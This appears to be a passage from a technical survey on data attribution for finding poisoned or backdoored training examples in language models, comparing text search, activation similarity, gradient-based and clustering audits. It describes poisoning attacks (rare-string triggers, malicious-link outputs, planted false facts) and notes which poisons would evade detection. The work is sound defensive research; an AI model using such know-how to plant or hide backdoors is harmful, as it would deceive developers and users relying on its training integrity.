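In a separate test on Qwen, 10% of the examples had a wrong answer and no trigger. Last-layer similarity had an AUPRC of 0.10, no better than chance, because activations at the end of the prompt don't show whether the answer that follows is right. Adding information about both the training example's error and the behaviour to be explained raised the AUPRC to 0.98 with an earlier layer, but to at most 0.56 with the last layer.

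### Evidence spread over many tokens

Long training documents can also hide the relevant tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents describing 50 invented functions, each of which returns a constant value. They then asked the model for a function's value, using different wording from the documents, and checked whether each method could find the documents that had taught it. A group of documents that teach the same fact resembles a group of poisoned examples, although these documents contain no backdoors.

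Most gradient methods did badly, and repetition made the better ones worse. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, the share of documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that influence functions with EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

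gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. Suppose the token that states a function's value has a probability of 0.99 and a filler word has 0.5. The usual loss multiplies the first token's gradient by 0.01 and the second's by 0.5, so the filler word counts 50 times as much. Cosine normalisation can't correct this, because it rescales the whole document and leaves the proportions between tokens unchanged.

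They therefore used the gradient of the negative log-odds and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. One test used 50 documents per function, plus distractors that copied the wording of the query but described other functions. With the usual loss, a plain product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, switching only to the log-odds raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

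The gradient of the log-odds is a tangent feature, since the log-odds are an output of the model and the sign change cancels in the product. The improved score is therefore close to an empirical NTK computed token by token, and it worked where ordinary loss gradients had failed. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained, then measured accuracy on a benchmark of real-world facts. With the improved score, accuracy fell by 23% instead of 7% for the product of gradients, and by 46% instead of 30% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so most of the gain came from the log-odds. Nobody appears to have tried this version on a backdoor.

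### Text search and embeddings

BM25, a standard formula for text search, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. It did well throughout the tests with invented functions because the function names were unique. Last-layer similarity did poorly in those tests.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, found the opposite in a test designed to make word matching less useful. They replaced names in the training texts, for example changing Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned false facts. They also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the ordinary data included safe answers, such as refusals, to similar prompts. For the false facts, the table shows the share of supporting texts that appeared in the top 50. For the unsafe examples, it shows the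 AUPRC. WildGuard is a classifier trained specifically to recognise unsafe text.

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | False facts | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | – | – |
| Last-layer similarity | 0.625 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.626 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Product of loss gradients | 0.226 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | – | 0.827 | 0.817 |

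On this model, last-layer similarity matched or beat both gradient methods. On a smaller model, Pythia-1B, the cosine of loss gradients traced facts better than last-layer similarity did (0.493 against 0.376). The safe look-alikes greatly lowered the scores of all three similarity methods but hardly affected WildGuard's. Last-layer similarity had the same weakness with the harmless "calibration protocol" notes, because examples with similar subjects and wording can still teach opposite behaviour. A safety classifier avoids this problem only when the attacker's output is recognisably unsafe.

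Newer methods may beat text search more consistently. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), which came out after *DATE-LM*, describes a method that takes training steps both towards and away from a sentence the model generated. The paper reports better results for this method than for BM25, text-embedding search and a recent gradient method.

### Auditing fine-tuning data

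Clustering can find poisoned text before anyone has seen an attack, at least in fairly easy tests. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each of four question-answering datasets, using each of four triggers separately, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the results. They compared GraCeFul, which clusters the examples' gradients, with CUBE, which clusters hidden activations. Their own method, GradSentry, examines each example separately. It computes the output layer's gradient as a matrix and flags the example if the largest singular values are nearly equal, which means that the gradient is spread across many directions.

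On one dataset with a rare string as the trigger, GraCeFul caught 88.5% of the poisoned examples with almost no false alarms. CUBE and GradSentry caught all of them, but judging by their F1 scores, only about 35% and 56% of the examples they flagged, respectively, were poisoned. When models were retrained without the flagged examples, the attack success rate was at most 0.3% for all three methods in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger.

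Detection was easier because the answer in every attack ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A search for repeated phrases might also have exposed the poison. GradSentry computes its gradients before fine-tuning, when the model hasn't learned any link between the trigger and the output, so it probably reacts mainly to the odd ending.

An attacker who writes ordinary-looking answers would be harder to catch. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from five benchmarks so that the same question could require a letter, a yes or no, or structured data. After a correction for noise, gradients had a cosine of about 0.4 when they came from different benchmarks but had the same type of answer, and about zero when they came from the same benchmark but had different types of answer. An audit that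 clusters gradients would therefore tend to group examples by answer format, and poisoned examples in a common format could be hard to distinguish from clean ones.

### What to try first

Text search is the best place to start when a bad output is already known. The BM25 search method needs no model or graphics processor, and it should work well when the trigger contains a rare word. It is much less likely to help when the trigger is a style or topic.

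The next step is to compare activations. Last-layer similarity needs one run of the model per example, and RepT adds a backward pass. On Llama-2-7B with LoRA, RepT took 0.37 hours, compared with 0.56 for LESS and 20 for an influence function. When all of the model's parameters had been fine-tuned, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. The defender should read the top results before deleting any, because they may include harmless examples with the same trigger or subject.

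If activations give unclear results, TracIn with the score of the specific wrong token is worth the extra computation, as long as the developer saved checkpoints during training. It needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. The log-odds version needs only the final model and may take less computation, but it is untested on backdoors.

Running RepT on 155 million pretraining documents would take more than 11,000 hours at the speed of the Llama-2-7B test, and longer if the documents were longer than Alpaca's short answers. A defender would first need to narrow the collection with text search or another fast filter, which could discard the poisoned documents if they share no unusual words with the query.
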